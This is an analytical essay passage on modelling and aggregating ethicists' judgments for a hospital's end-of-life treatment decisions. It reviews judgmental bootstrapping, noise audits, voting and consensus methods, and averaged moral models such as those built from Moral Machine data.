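A smaller average error doesn't always mean more right decisions. Suppose the hospital continues treatment whenever the score is above 0.5, and ethicists' leanings and noise follow a bell curve. For a patient whose right score is 0.30, the model (trained on a large pool) outputs 0.45 and is right every time, while a single ethicist would be wrong about 41 per cent of the time. For a patient whose right score is 0.45, the model outputs 0.60 and is wrong every time, while a single ethicist would be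 right about a third of the time.

The model also beats the average ethicist, but with these numbers about one ethicist in three has a lower mean squared error than the model. An ethicist who leans 0.15 toward stopping exactly cancels the shared bias, so her only remaining error is momentary noise. Averaging treats her leaning as scatter, although it is the part of her judgment that the others lack.

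### Models that outperform the judges they copy

Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1960s as judgmental bootstrapping, which means fitting a simple formula to a person's judgments and then using the formula in the person's place. The best-known early test is Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using 11 scores from each patient's personality test. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weights on the 11 scores that best reproduced that person's ratings, without using the patients' diagnoses. He then compared the psychologist's ratings and the formula's with the diagnoses of psychosis or neurosis.

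The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The typical formula had a correlation of 0.31, and 86 per cent of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologist whose ratings they were based on. When Goldberg built formulas from only a seventh of the profiles and tested them on the rest, 79 per cent were still more accurate than the psychologist.

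His explanation uses an equation from earlier research on judgment. Leaving aside patterns that a weighted sum cannot capture, a judge's accuracy is the product of three numbers: how well the judge's weights match the best possible weights (0.68 for the typical psychologist), how well the best weights predict the diagnosis (0.46), and how consistently the judge applies their own weights (0.77). A formula that uses the judge's weights applies them with perfect consistency, so the third number becomes 1 and the formula's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The psychologists picked up some patterns that the formula missed, but these added less to their accuracy than inconsistency took away.

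Averaging the psychologists' ratings helped more than modelling them. The average rating of all 29 psychologists had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, while a formula fitted to that average reached only 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, and the formula still lost the subtler patterns. On this evidence, a hospital that could ask all ten ethicists about every patient would gain little accuracy from a model of them, though the model would save much of their time.

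The best single psychologist, at 0.39, beat the whole group, but Goldberg could identify that person only because he had the diagnoses. He tried to find the best judge without the diagnoses and failed. The accurate judges could not be identified by their consistency, and those who disagreed most with the group tended to produce either very good models or very bad ones. The hospital has the same difficulty with its dissenting ethicist, who may be the one in three who beats the model or may be less accurate than everyone else.

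In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) tested whether the formula captures the judge's wisdom, as Goldberg's result might suggest. He compared models of judges with formulas that kept only the direction of each feature's effect and used weights he and a colleague had chosen at random. He also tried giving every feature equal weight. The table shows the average correlation with the true outcome in five data sets.

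| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
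| Values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own, and equal weights did better in every row. Dawes thought the judges' contribution was knowing which features to look at and which way each one points, since people are good at selecting information but bad at combining it. For a moral model, it would not matter much if the ethicists were unsure how heavily to weigh each consideration, provided they chose the right considerations and the right direction for each. But an ethicist who treats a disability as a reason to stop treatment has the direction wrong, and if most of the pool does the same, applying their view more consistently makes the mistake more consistent too. Goldberg quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who wrote in 1965 that a model of several judges also copies the misconceptions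 they share.

Later reviews confirm that models of judges usually predict outcomes better than the judges do. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined 78 papers covering 259 judgment tasks and nearly 320,000 individual judgments. People's judgments correlated 0.55 with the outcome on average, and models of those people correlated 0.64. Most of the tasks were laboratory exercises, often with only two or three pieces of information. The models' advantage was smaller when judges had more expertise, and when they had to work out the relevant facts for themselves, as an ethicist at the bedside does, instead of receiving them as a list of numbers.

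Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, included only tasks that resemble real decisions and excluded those in which judges learned from feedback. Models outperformed the judges in 42 of 52 tasks. Their average gain in correlation was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, and the margin of error for the gain over experts included zero.

### The missing outcome

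All of these studies had an outcome to check the judges against, such as a diagnosis, a grade or a bankruptcy. Karelaia and Hogarth excluded every study without one, because they could not have calculated whether the judge or the model was more accurate. Moral cases have no such outcome. The nearest equivalent in Kaufmann and Wittmann's review is a group of four tasks in which people were scored against a subjective standard, such as one physician's opinion. The models gained 0.03 on those tasks, with a margin of error from −0.19 to 0.25, so their advantage is least certain on the tasks that most resemble the hospital's.

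Goldberg argued that if models beat judges where outcomes are available, they should also do so where outcomes are unknown. This is reasonable when an outcome exists but nobody has recorded it, though it assumes that the judges are at least partly right. A study that Dawes describes shows how that assumption can fail. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw, and rated the severity of each case. The ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, although the coded features did predict survival when a statistician weighted them. According to Kaufmann and Wittmann's figures, replacing the doctors with models of their ratings changed the correlation with survival by −0.01. A model of these experts would have been consistent but useless for predicting survival, and researchers could tell only because they knew when the patients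 died.

### Noise audits

We can measure how much experts' judgments scatter without an outcome to check them against. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein explain this with targets at a shooting range in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from their 2021 book *Noise*. The front of the targets shows that one team's shots cluster below and to the left of the bullseye (bias) while another's are spread across the target (noise). The back has no bullseye, so it shows which team scatters its shots but not whether a tight cluster is in the right place.

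A noise audit measures how much professionals disagree when they judge the same cases separately, and it can be done without knowing the correct answers. In an audit at an insurance company, described by Kahneman in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), about 50 specialists priced realistic cases. The researchers took the difference between two randomly chosen specialists' answers and divided it by the average of the two. When they asked 828 executives from various industries how much variation they expected among experts, the median answer was 10 per cent. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?*, the median difference at the insurer was 55 per cent for underwriters setting prices and 43 per cent for staff settling claims.

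Criminal sentencing is closer to ethics, because a sentence is partly a judgment of what someone deserves. Simple Justice's *The Sound of Uniqueness* (2021) quotes an account of a 1981 study in which 208 US federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 cases. Kahneman told UBS that sentences for a single case could range from 15 days to 15 years.

Slides published by the National Academies divide noise into three kinds, which also apply to the hospital's ethicists. Level noise is a difference in general severity, as when one ethicist favours stopping more often than the others across all files. Pattern noise is a personal reaction to particular cases, as when an ethicist who is generally strict is lenient toward patients with young children. Both are forms of personal leaning, while occasion noise is momentary. According to the slides, pattern noise is the largest of the three. This matters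 because two ethicists with identical averages can still disagree about nearly every patient.

The hospital could audit its ethicists by having each one score 40 files, then score them again three months later in shuffled order. With the spreads assumed above, the average squared difference between one ethicist's two scores for a file would be 0.02, and half of that, 0.01, is the variance of momentary noise. The average squared difference between two ethicists' scores for the same file would be 0.10, and half of that, 0.05, is the variance from momentary noise and personal leaning together. Subtracting the 0.01 for momentary noise leaves 0.04 for personal leaning. The audit therefore estimates two of the three numbers in the error calculation. It can't estimate the third, the 0.0225 from shared bias, because a shared bias shifts every score equally, so the differences between scores would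 be the same whether it were 0.15, 0.30 or zero.

Researchers have measured this kind of instability in moral choices, though with paid participants instead of ethicists. Participants in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) repeatedly chose which of two patients should get a kidney. Nearly everyone should agree on three of the repeated cases, and three were controversial, so the researchers could compare disagreement between people with each person's own stability. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) used a similar design with 1,410 participants. The patients differed in eight respects, including dependent children, alcohol use before diagnosis and past violent crimes. Six cases appeared twice in each session and were repeated across sessions.

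Someone who chooses Patient A in March and Patient B in June may have been careless once, or may have thought about it and changed her mind. Asking her the same question several more times helps to distinguish these cases. If she answers A, B, A, B, she is probably wavering, but if she answers A, A, B, B, B, she may have reconsidered. A model fitted to all five of those answers would weight them equally, so A would get two fifths of the weight even if she had abandoned it.

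### If there is no right score

The calculation so far assumes that each file has a right score. *Noise* makes a similar assumption, and John Kay's *Book Review* (2021) describes the book's world as one of "bullseyes waiting to be hit." People disagree about whether moral questions have right answers, and what happens to the formula depends on which of two situations the hospital is in.

If there is a right score that nobody knows, the shared bias is real but nobody can detect it from the verdicts. An average verdict of 0.65 could be a right score of 0.50 plus a bias of 0.15, or a right score of 0.65 with no bias, and both would produce the same labels and the same model. The 69 per cent would still be true of the model, but no one could calculate it from the ethicists' answers.

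If there is no right score, bias cannot be measured. The first two terms of the formula merge into one, the pool's average verdict, leaving only personal leaning and momentary noise as separate quantities. The model still removes a variance of 0.05, but it no longer makes sense to call that 69 per cent of the *error*. Hai-Jew (2023), in *Book review*, quotes the book's own statement that the equation for overall error "does not apply to evaluative judgments," because the idea of an error depends on a true value.

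The hospital could still measure the bias of its ethicists' quick judgments relative to their slow ones. If quick scores averaged 0.65 and slow scores on the same files averaged 0.55, the bias would be 0.10. But this number measures how far the ethicists fall short of their own standards, so it is irrelevant to a critic who rejects those standards.

Without a right score, it is also less clear that scatter is a fault. *Signal failure*, a review in Prospect, asks what the "signal" is supposed to be if disagreement counts as noise. Momentary noise can reasonably be called a fault, since an ethicist who learns that she scored the same file 0.45 in March and 0.65 in June will usually not want to defend both scores. But her personal leaning may be a considered view about how much a patient's casual remarks should count, and she could give reasons for it. Kahneman and colleagues' strongest argument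 for also reducing the scatter that comes from personal leanings is fairness. In one study they cite, asylum cases were assigned to judges at random, and one judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants while another admitted 88 per cent. An applicant can object to having the outcome depend on which judge is assigned without knowing the right admission rate. This objection supports applying the same standard to everyone, but it doesn't settle whose standard that should be.

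Sometimes people can also improve a decision without agreeing on values. Dawes reports that in the 1970s Denver was arguing over which bullet its police should carry. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what mattered, then had ballistics experts rate each bullet on how well it stopped an attacker, how seriously it injured the person hit and how much it endangered bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on how much weight to give each point, so the researchers weighted them equally. The winning bullet was better than the existing one on all three points, so it was an improvement whatever the true weights were. A choice between a bullet that stops attackers better and one that injures fewer people would have depended on the weights, and most of the files that reach the hospital's ethicists involve that kind of conflict.

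### Features that accompany the experts' reasons

A model can reproduce verdicts without reproducing the thinking behind them. Dawes calls such models "paramorphic", a word he takes from the psychologist Paul Hoffman. A weighted average can simulate what a judge does even though she doesn't compute one in her head. This difference is harmless as long as the model and the judge reach the same verdicts, and they may disagree only when a patient is unusual.

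Suppose the ethicists care about the chance of recovery and give no weight to age. Among the hospital's past patients, younger people tended to have better chances, with a correlation of 0.8 between youth and a good prognosis. A formula that gave youth as much weight as prognosis would then have a correlation of 0.95 with the ethicists' scores. It would pass most tests on held-back files, because age and prognosis are correlated there too. But it would give a fit 85-year-old with an excellent chance of recovery a lower score because of her age.

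With enough clean data, a model would learn to predict the ethicists' verdicts from prognosis alone, but real files are rarely that clean. If doctors record prognosis only roughly, as "poor", "fair" or "good", age carries extra information about the prognosis the ethicists had in mind, and a model that uses age will predict their verdicts better. Small samples make the problem worse. Dawes recommends at least 15 or 20 cases per feature before trusting fitted weights over equal ones. METHAD, though a different kind of model, had 69 cases for the 20 items on its form.

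This fault is separate from shared bias, because the model in the example discriminates by age and the ethicists do not. The hospital can test for it without knowing any moral truth. It can write pairs of files that differ only in the patient's age and give them to both the ethicists and the model. If the model's scores differ within a pair and the ethicists' don't, the model is relying on age, which was correlated with the ethicists' reasons but was not one of them.

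### Unfamiliar cases

A model approaches the pool's average verdict only on the kinds of case the pool has judged. On other kinds, its output depends on how it extends the pattern it has learned. Suppose all 400 files concern patients between 40 and 90, and average scores fall steadily from 0.8 at age 40 to 0.3 at age 90. A straight line fitted to these scores drops by 0.01 a year. If the hospital then uses the model for a newborn with a fatal and painful condition, the line gives 1.2, which the program cuts to 1.0, meaning "certainly continue". The ethicists, if asked, might average 0.20. With their usual shared bias of 0.15 subtracted, the right score would be 0.05. The model's answer is far from both, and averaging over more ethicists would not have helped, because the error comes from extending the line to an age far outside the files.

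More flexible models can fit patterns that a straight line cannot, but they too have no verdicts to learn from in a region without training cases. Testing on held-back cases will not expose this problem if those cases come from the same source as the training data. METHAD's average error of 0.23 on unseen cases, for instance, was measured on cases from the same seven collections that supplied its training data.

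Sometimes the unfamiliar element is a single fact. Hai-Jew recounts the "broken-leg" example from *Noise*, in which someone who regularly goes to the cinema will probably miss tonight's film because they have just broken a leg. A hospital file could contain a similar fact, such as a note that the patient's son will arrive from Australia on Saturday. All ten ethicists might agree to continue treatment until then. A model whose form has no place for the note would give the same score with or without it.

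Doctors could be allowed to overrule the model when they see such a fact, but this can bring back the variation the model was meant to remove. Dawes describes a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor that stopped using Goldberg's formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, although no clinician had matched its accuracy. Staff notice a formula's errors more easily than their own inconsistency. A narrower rule would let a doctor set the model aside only for a fact that its form does not record, and would send the case to the ethicists rather than let the doctor decide. Psychiatrists could compare such a rule with the formula by counting correct diagnoses, but the ethicists can check only whether overruling the model brings the answers closer to their own.

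## How disagreement among experts becomes one verdict

So far the hospital has labelled each file with its ethicists' average answer. Averaging is one aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many verdicts into one. Other rules can produce the opposite verdict from the same ten ethicists' answers.

Ten ethicists might disagree about whether to continue treating a man with a severe brain injury. Six lean slightly toward continuing and score his file 0.6, while four think continuing would be clearly wrong and score it 0.1. The table compares four rules for reaching one verdict, assuming the hospital continues treatment when an average score is above 0.5.

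| Rule | Result | What the hospital does |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | "continue", by six to four | continues |
| Average score | 0.40 | stops |
| Votes weighted by estimated reliability | "stop", with 98 per cent probability | stops |
| Whole distribution | six scores of 0.6 and four of 0.1 | still has to decide |

For the weighted vote, suppose the hospital believes that the four are right on 90 per cent of such files and the six on 70 per cent. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that both answers are equally likely to be right before anyone votes. Each vote to stop then multiplies the odds in favour of stopping by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and each vote to continue multiplies the odds in favour of continuing by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. The four votes to stop give a combined factor of 9⁴, or 6,561, and the six votes to continue give (7/3)⁶, or about 161. The odds are therefore about 41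 to 1 for stopping, a probability of 98 per cent. If all ten ethicists were right 70 per cent of the time, the same votes would give a probability of 84 per cent for continuing. The verdict depends on the estimates of reliability, which the hospital has no obvious way to obtain.

A majority vote ignores how strongly people hold their views. An average takes strength into account, but gives extra influence to anyone who habitually uses the ends of the scale. It also gives the same 0.40 to this file, where the panel is divided, and to a file that all ten ethicists scored 0.40, where they agree but are unsure. Reporting the whole distribution preserves that difference, so the hospital could send divided files to a meeting. But a doctor who has to act tonight still needs a rule for what to do when the panel is divided.

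### How a 60/40 split becomes a constant "yes"

Suppose the hospital collects only yes-or-no verdicts, and 60 per cent of the verdicts on 100 similar files are "continue". A well-trained model gives each file a 0.6 chance of "continue", which accurately reflects the panel's split. Engineers often then set the model to output only the more likely label. The model then outputs "continue" for all 100 files, and the view of four ethicists in ten has no effect on any patient.

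Common ways of scoring models encourage this. If the engineers compare each answer with the verdict of one randomly chosen ethicist, a model that always answers "continue" matches 60 per cent of the time. A model that answered "continue" on a random 60 files and "stop" on the other 40 would reproduce the panel's split but match only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 per cent. The constant answer is also morally better in one respect, because random answers would treat similar patients differently. But the hospital can treat similar patients the same way and still print the 0.6 next to the instruction, so that nobody mistakes a narrow majority for unanimity.

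Chatbots can produce even less variety than this without being set to choose the likelier label. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) used 14 choices from an earlier study of people's judgments. Each choice was between two patients who needed the same kidney and who differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependants. The researchers put the choices to each chatbot 60 times. Among the human answers, 17.31 per cent went against the majority choice, compared with between 0.24 and 6.19 per cent for the eight chatbots in the comparison. Dickerson and colleagues defend comparing one system's repeated answers with those of many different people on the grounds that a deployed system would face many queries, so the spread that matters is its own.

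In another test, respondents could also choose to flip a coin. People used this option in most scenarios, but the 2024 and 2025 chatbots rarely did. Rewording the option, for example as "I need more information", made little difference for most chatbots.

The researchers then trained four open models on 30 choices from each of 132 people and tested them on another 10 from each. When people had to pick a patient, training raised the best model's accuracy from 58 per cent to 77 per cent, about as good as a simple decision tree. When people could also flip a coin, its accuracy reached 66 per cent. The trained models now flipped coins, but in more than 60 per cent of those flips the person had chosen a patient, and the models missed more than 75 per cent of people's flips.

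Some of that failure is unavoidable, because the input described the patients but not the person choosing. Suppose that, for every pair, 30 per cent of people choose to flip a coin. A model that predicted coin flips equally often, but at random, would be wrong in 70 per cent of those predictions and miss 70 per cent of the people's actual flips. A better test of whether a model preserves a panel's indecision is whether it gives the coin flip a probability of 0.3 on pairs where 30 per cent of people choose it. Dickerson and colleagues similarly suggest that training may have to aim at the distribution of human choices instead of single answers.

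### When a majority is more reliable than its members

A hospital might defend majority voting by arguing that a majority is more likely to be right than any one ethicist. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet showed when this is true. Suppose one of two answers is right, each judge has the same probability, above one half, of choosing it, and the judges' errors are independent. Then the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of judges (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

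With nine judges, the majority is right when at least five of them are. If each judge is independently right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right 90 per cent of the time. But if all nine copy their answer from one textbook that is right 70 per cent of the time, they are right or wrong together, and the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time. If they are independent but each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 27 per cent of the time, and adding more such judges lowers that percentage.

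The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that people who never influence one another can still err together because they share evidence, concepts or methods. The hospital's ethicists answer separately, but they all read the same summary of each patient. Suppose that 80 per cent of the summaries are fair and the rest are misleading. If each ethicist is right about 80 per cent of patients with fair summaries and 30 per cent of patients with misleading ones, each is right 70 per cent of the time overall. A majority of nine would then be right about 80 per cent of the time, instead of the 90 per cent it would reach if their errors were independent. A majority of nine thousand would do no better, because it would be right about nearly every patient with a fair summary and wrong about nearly every patient with a misleading one.

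The theorem also requires a right answer that does not depend on the panel's vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this could be a standard that a society constructed before the panel met. It need not be a moral fact independent of all human minds. If the right answer were whatever the panel decided, every majority would be right by definition, and enlarging the panel could not make it more reliable.

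When experts differ in ability, a majority vote can also be less accurate than the best expert alone. If one ethicist is right 90 per cent of the time and two colleagues are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 79 per cent of the time. The hospital would do better to ask only the best ethicist, if it could identify her.

### Inferring an answer key from agreement

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives a way to estimate each observer's error rate in compiling patient records when nobody knows the true answers. The method is now commonly used to combine labels from many people. Toloka's *DawidSkene* documentation describes one version of the software, which alternates between two steps. It first estimates the probability of each possible answer to each question, using the workers' responses and its current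 estimate of their errors. Then it re-estimates the workers' errors by comparing their responses with those probabilities. The program keeps separate error rates for each true answer, so it can detect an observer who often overlooks a symptom but never reports one that isn't there.

Weighting experts by how often they agree with one another works well for finding careless people. If nine ethicists read the files and a tenth clicks at random, her answers will match the others' only by chance, and the program will learn to give her answers almost no weight.

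A program that weights experts by their estimated accuracy works less well when the experts disagree on principle. Suppose ten ethicists judge 100 files. They all answer "continue" on 30 and "stop" on another 30. On the other 40, the same six always answer "continue" and the same four always answer "stop", because the two groups disagree about how much a patient's casual remarks should count. If the program starts from the majority vote, its first answer key matches the six on every file, so the six make no errors against it and the four make 40 each. The program therefore gives the six more weight, which confirms the key, and it ends up rating the six as perfect and the four as wrong on 40 files out of 100. A key that followed the four would fit the answers less well, because it would count six people as unreliable instead of four.

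The program would produce the same key even if the four were right about every patient. A key that reverses all of the program's answers, and treats the ethicists as wrong wherever the program counted them right, would fit their verdicts exactly as well. Analysts exclude this reversed key by assuming that people are right more often than not, for instance by starting from the majority vote. That assumption may be reasonable, but it comes from the analysts, not from the verdicts. The resulting key represents the group's view, and calling it the truth requires separate evidence that the group tends to be right.

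Cultural consensus theory, which anthropologists developed in the 1980s, uses similar mathematics but openly treats the answer key as the group's beliefs. A researcher who asks villagers which illnesses are contagious may want to know what the village believes, whether or not a doctor would agree. In the simplest version, for yes-or-no questions, each villager knows the village's answer to some share of the questions and guesses on the rest. This share is the villager's "competence."

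If two people's competences are *a* and *b*, both know the answer to a share *ab* of the questions, and on the rest they match half the time by luck. They therefore match at a rate of *ab* + (1 − *ab*)/2. Doubling this rate and subtracting 1 gives *ab*. Suppose Anna and Ben match on 86 per cent of questions, Anna and Carla on 72.5 per cent, and Ben and Carla on 70 per cent. The products of their competences are then 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. Multiplying the two products that involve Anna and dividing by the one that doesn't gives 0.81, which is the square of her competence. Anna's competence is therefore 0.9, Ben's is 0.8 and Carla's is 0.5. The researcher can use these to weight their answers and work out the village's answer key without knowing any of it at the start. "Competence" here means only knowledge of what the group thinks, so someone who correctly rejected a village superstition would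 score lower for it.

The calculation assumes that the group has a single key, and the theory includes a test of this assumption. The test uses factor analysis, a statistical technique that breaks a table of agreement between people into components and measures the size of each. If everyone draws on the same key, the largest component should, by a common rule of thumb, be at least three times as large as the next. In the hospital's divided panel, ethicists in the same group agree on all 100 files and those in different groups agree on 60. After correction for luck, these rates become 1 and 0.2. The two components then have sizes of 6.4 and 3.6, a ratio of 1.8, so the panel fails the test. The hospital learns that the four ethicists whom the Dawid–Skene program marked as unreliable have a coherent view of their own.

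The test can miss small groups of dissenters. If only two of the ten ethicists held the dissenting view, the ratio would be 4.3, the panel would pass, and the two would appear to have low competence. Passing also doesn't show that the key is correct, since a strong shared bias would help a panel pass.

### When the reasons and the conclusion conflict

Hospitals usually want reasons as well as a verdict, and combining experts' judgments on each separately can produce a contradiction. Suppose three ethicists agree that treatment should stop if the patient would have refused it and has no realistic chance of recovery, and should otherwise continue.

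| | Patient would have refused | No realistic chance of recovery | Stop treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethicist 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Ethicist 2 | yes | no | no |
| Ethicist 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each ethicist is consistent, yet the majority accepts both reasons for stopping and rejects stopping. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. In their first example, which comes from legal scholars and has the same pattern, three judges must decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant breached it, and so whether the defendant is liable. In another, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. They agree only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these claims, so two out of three accept each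 claim, but all three vote against the sacrifice.

The same conflict can arise between two models trained on the same experts. A model that learns only the ethicists' final verdicts will predict "continue" for the patient in the table, while one that learns their majority view on each reason and then applies their principle will predict "stop". A tool that gives both a score and a verbal justification, like the one Meier hopes for, could contradict itself if it took the score from the ethicists' verdicts and the justification from their most popular reasons. Two thirds of a panel can accept one reason, two thirds another, and one third both, without any conflict. The contradiction appears only when a rule turns each of these shares into a yes or no.

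List and Pettit prove that replacing majority voting with another rule cannot fully solve the problem. Their result applies when two or more people judge a set of claims that includes two independent claims, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. They require a rule that accepts every possible combination of rational individual judgments, gives no person special weight, and treats every claim the same way. No such rule always produces a group position that takes a side on every claim, is consistent, and includes whatever follows from it.

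A group therefore has to give something up. If its members can be lined up so that, on each claim, everyone who accepts it stands to one side of everyone who rejects it, majority voting works for an odd number of members and gives the judgments of the person in the middle. Otherwise, the group can let one person decide, or vote only on the reasons and accept whatever conclusion follows, though its members may disagree about which claims count as reasons. It can also require a larger majority and leave some claims undecided. With three claims, requiring more than two thirds of the members to support each accepted claim guarantees consistency. Ten ethicists would need at least seven votes, so a panel that split six to four on a claim would have no collective answer on it.

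Voting on the reasons is attractive for a hospital that has to explain its decisions to families, because its explanations will support its instructions. But the hospital will sometimes stop treatment when most of its ethicists, or even all of them, would have continued.

### Averaging people's values

Another approach is to combine people's general priorities before any particular case arises. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) did this with 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people on Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. These people were ordinary internet users, but the same method could combine the priorities of ethicists.

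For each voter, the researchers fitted a set of weights on 23 features of the possible victims, such as how many there were, whether they were crossing legally, and how many were women, doctors or dogs. A voter's score for an outcome is the sum of its features, each multiplied by that voter's weight for it. They then averaged the weights of all 1.3 million voters into a single set, which a car could use in a split second to pick the outcome with the highest score.

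Noothigattu and colleagues tested the averaged model on 3,000 new dilemmas. It chose the same outcome as a simulated vote among the individual models in 98.2 per cent of dilemmas with two options and 95.1 per cent of those with ten. Averaging therefore loses little compared with holding the simulated vote, but the test did not check whether the choices were right or whether real voters would have made them. Each voter had answered only about 14 questions. In a separate simulation with artificial voters, models built from 30 answers per voter picked the same winner as the voters' true preferences only 84.3 per cent of the time. The researchers acknowledge that 14 answers may be too few. They point to a food charity where a few dozen well-informed people, such as staff, donors and volunteers, answered up to 100 questions each, and the resulting models predicted their choices with about 90 per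 cent accuracy.

The researchers also prove that, under their statistical model, a wide range of voting rules would accept the same winner. This result applies to the single averaged model, so the choice of rule may matter little at that stage, but the averaging has already determined how much influence each voter has.

Ariel Procaccia, one of the system's creators, said it would kill a criminal rather than someone who was not a criminal, and a homeless person rather than someone with a home. The Outline's *What would the average human do?* reported his remarks and also quoted the law professor James Grimmelmann, who objected that such a system is only as ethical as large numbers of people are. Procaccia defended it as a form of democracy, which he thinks works overall even though people sometimes make decisions that others reject. His defense is about who is entitled to decide, so it gives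 a hospital less reason to average the answers of ten ethicists, whom nobody elected and whom the hospital chose for their judgment.

#### What happens to a minority

Averaging has a flaw even as a democratic method. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies a population of two groups, each with priorities that all its members share. The weights a group gives to different considerations form an arrow, whose direction shows how the group trades one consideration against another. The angle between the two arrows measures the groups' disagreement. At 90 degrees they disagree about half of all possible pairs of options, and at 180 degrees about all of them.

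The fraction of disputed cases that the minority wins is the angle between the majority's arrow and the averaged arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. If the population is split 60/40 and the groups' arrows are 90 degrees apart, the averaged arrow lies 33.7 degrees from the majority's, so the minority wins 37 per cent of disputes. If the groups' arrows are 150 degrees apart, the averaged arrow lies 38.3 degrees from the majority's, and the minority wins 26 per cent. A minority thus wins less than its share of the population even when everyone answers honestly, and the shortfall grows as the groups move further apart.

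Averaging also rewards exaggeration. In the case of the man with the brain injury, the average score was 0.40, so the hospital stopped treatment. If the six ethicists who leaned toward continuing had anticipated this, they could have reported 1.0 instead of 0.6 and raised the average to 0.64. The other four could have lowered their scores from 0.1 to 0 in response, but the average would still have been 0.60, and treatment would have continued, as it would have under a majority vote.

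Feffer and colleagues prove more generally that the majority in their two-group model wins every dispute whenever there is a stable outcome, in which neither group can gain by changing its report. With a 60/40 split, a stable outcome exists only if the groups are less than about 138 degrees apart. Ethicists labelling old files for a research project have little reason to exaggerate, but they might if they knew that the hospital would use their scores to decide how to treat future patients.

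Taking the median weight on each feature instead of the average removes the incentive to exaggerate in this two-group setting, but the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Following the priorities of one person chosen at random is proportional, since a 40 per cent minority gets its way 40 per cent of the time, and nobody gains by lying. But if a hospital drew a new ethicist for each patient, decisions would again depend on which ethicist a patient happened to get, which the model was supposed to prevent.

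Another approach gives a minority that loses several disputes more influence over later ones. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tests such rules on Moral Machine data, with countries as the voters and options chosen to produce strong disagreement. In these tests, a single combined model performed much like a rule that picks the option with the most approvals, which suggests a bias toward majority opinion. Taking turns makes sense when the same people live with all the decisions, as when housemates choose films. But a patient could reasonably object if their treatment depended on which group of ethicists had lost the previous few cases.

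### Combining rival theories

Ethicists often disagree because they accept different moral theories, so a system can also combine the theories themselves. Some philosophers recommend that anyone unsure which theory is true choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. To calculate this for an option, one multiplies how good it is under each theory by one's confidence in that theory, then adds the results. Unlike a majority vote, this method lets a theory with less support determine the choice when much more is at stake under that theory than under the others.

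Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, combined three language models into one system. They trained one on examples meant to reflect utilitarianism (which judges actions by their effects on well-being), one on deontology (duties and permissions), and one on virtue ethics (character). They gave the theories equal weight, citing as a reason a survey in which 32 per cent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, 31 per cent deontology and 37 per cent virtue ethics.

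The theories do not share a unit of measurement, so the researchers divided each theory's scores by their standard deviation across the options under consideration. With only two options, this turns the method into a majority vote among theories, and it loses the sensitivity to stakes that was its main attraction. Suppose the utilitarian model scores continuing at 0.9 and stopping at 0.1, while the other two models each score continuing at 0.49 and stopping at 0.51. The raw scores add up to 1.88 for continuing and 1.12 for stopping. But with two options the standard deviation is always half the gap between the scores, so after the division every theory has a gap of exactly 2. Each theory then counts equally, and stopping wins by two to one. The original proposal avoids this by measuring spread over a wide, representative set of actions, but Takeshita and colleagues found such a set difficult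 to choose.

On a test of everyday moral judgments, the combined system matched the test's labels 82.3 per cent of the time, while the single-theory models scored between 71.5 and 77.1 per cent. Condorcet's theorem predicts this kind of gain. Three independent judges with the same accuracies as the three models would reach about 84 per cent by majority vote. But the test did not cover controversial topics, and its labels came from crowdworkers, who also supplied the training examples for all three theories. For the utilitarian examples, the crowdworkers judged only the well-being of the person described, although utilitarianism counts the well-being of everyone affected.

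Takeshita and colleagues also asked three doctoral students in philosophy to compare the combined system with Delphi, a model trained on everyday moral judgments without reference to any theory. The students accepted the combined system's answers on 14 of 16 pairs of actions and Delphi's on 13, a difference too small to show that either is better. All three thought that neither system would help an expert in ethics, because the answers come without reasons.

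## How the choice of experts changes the result

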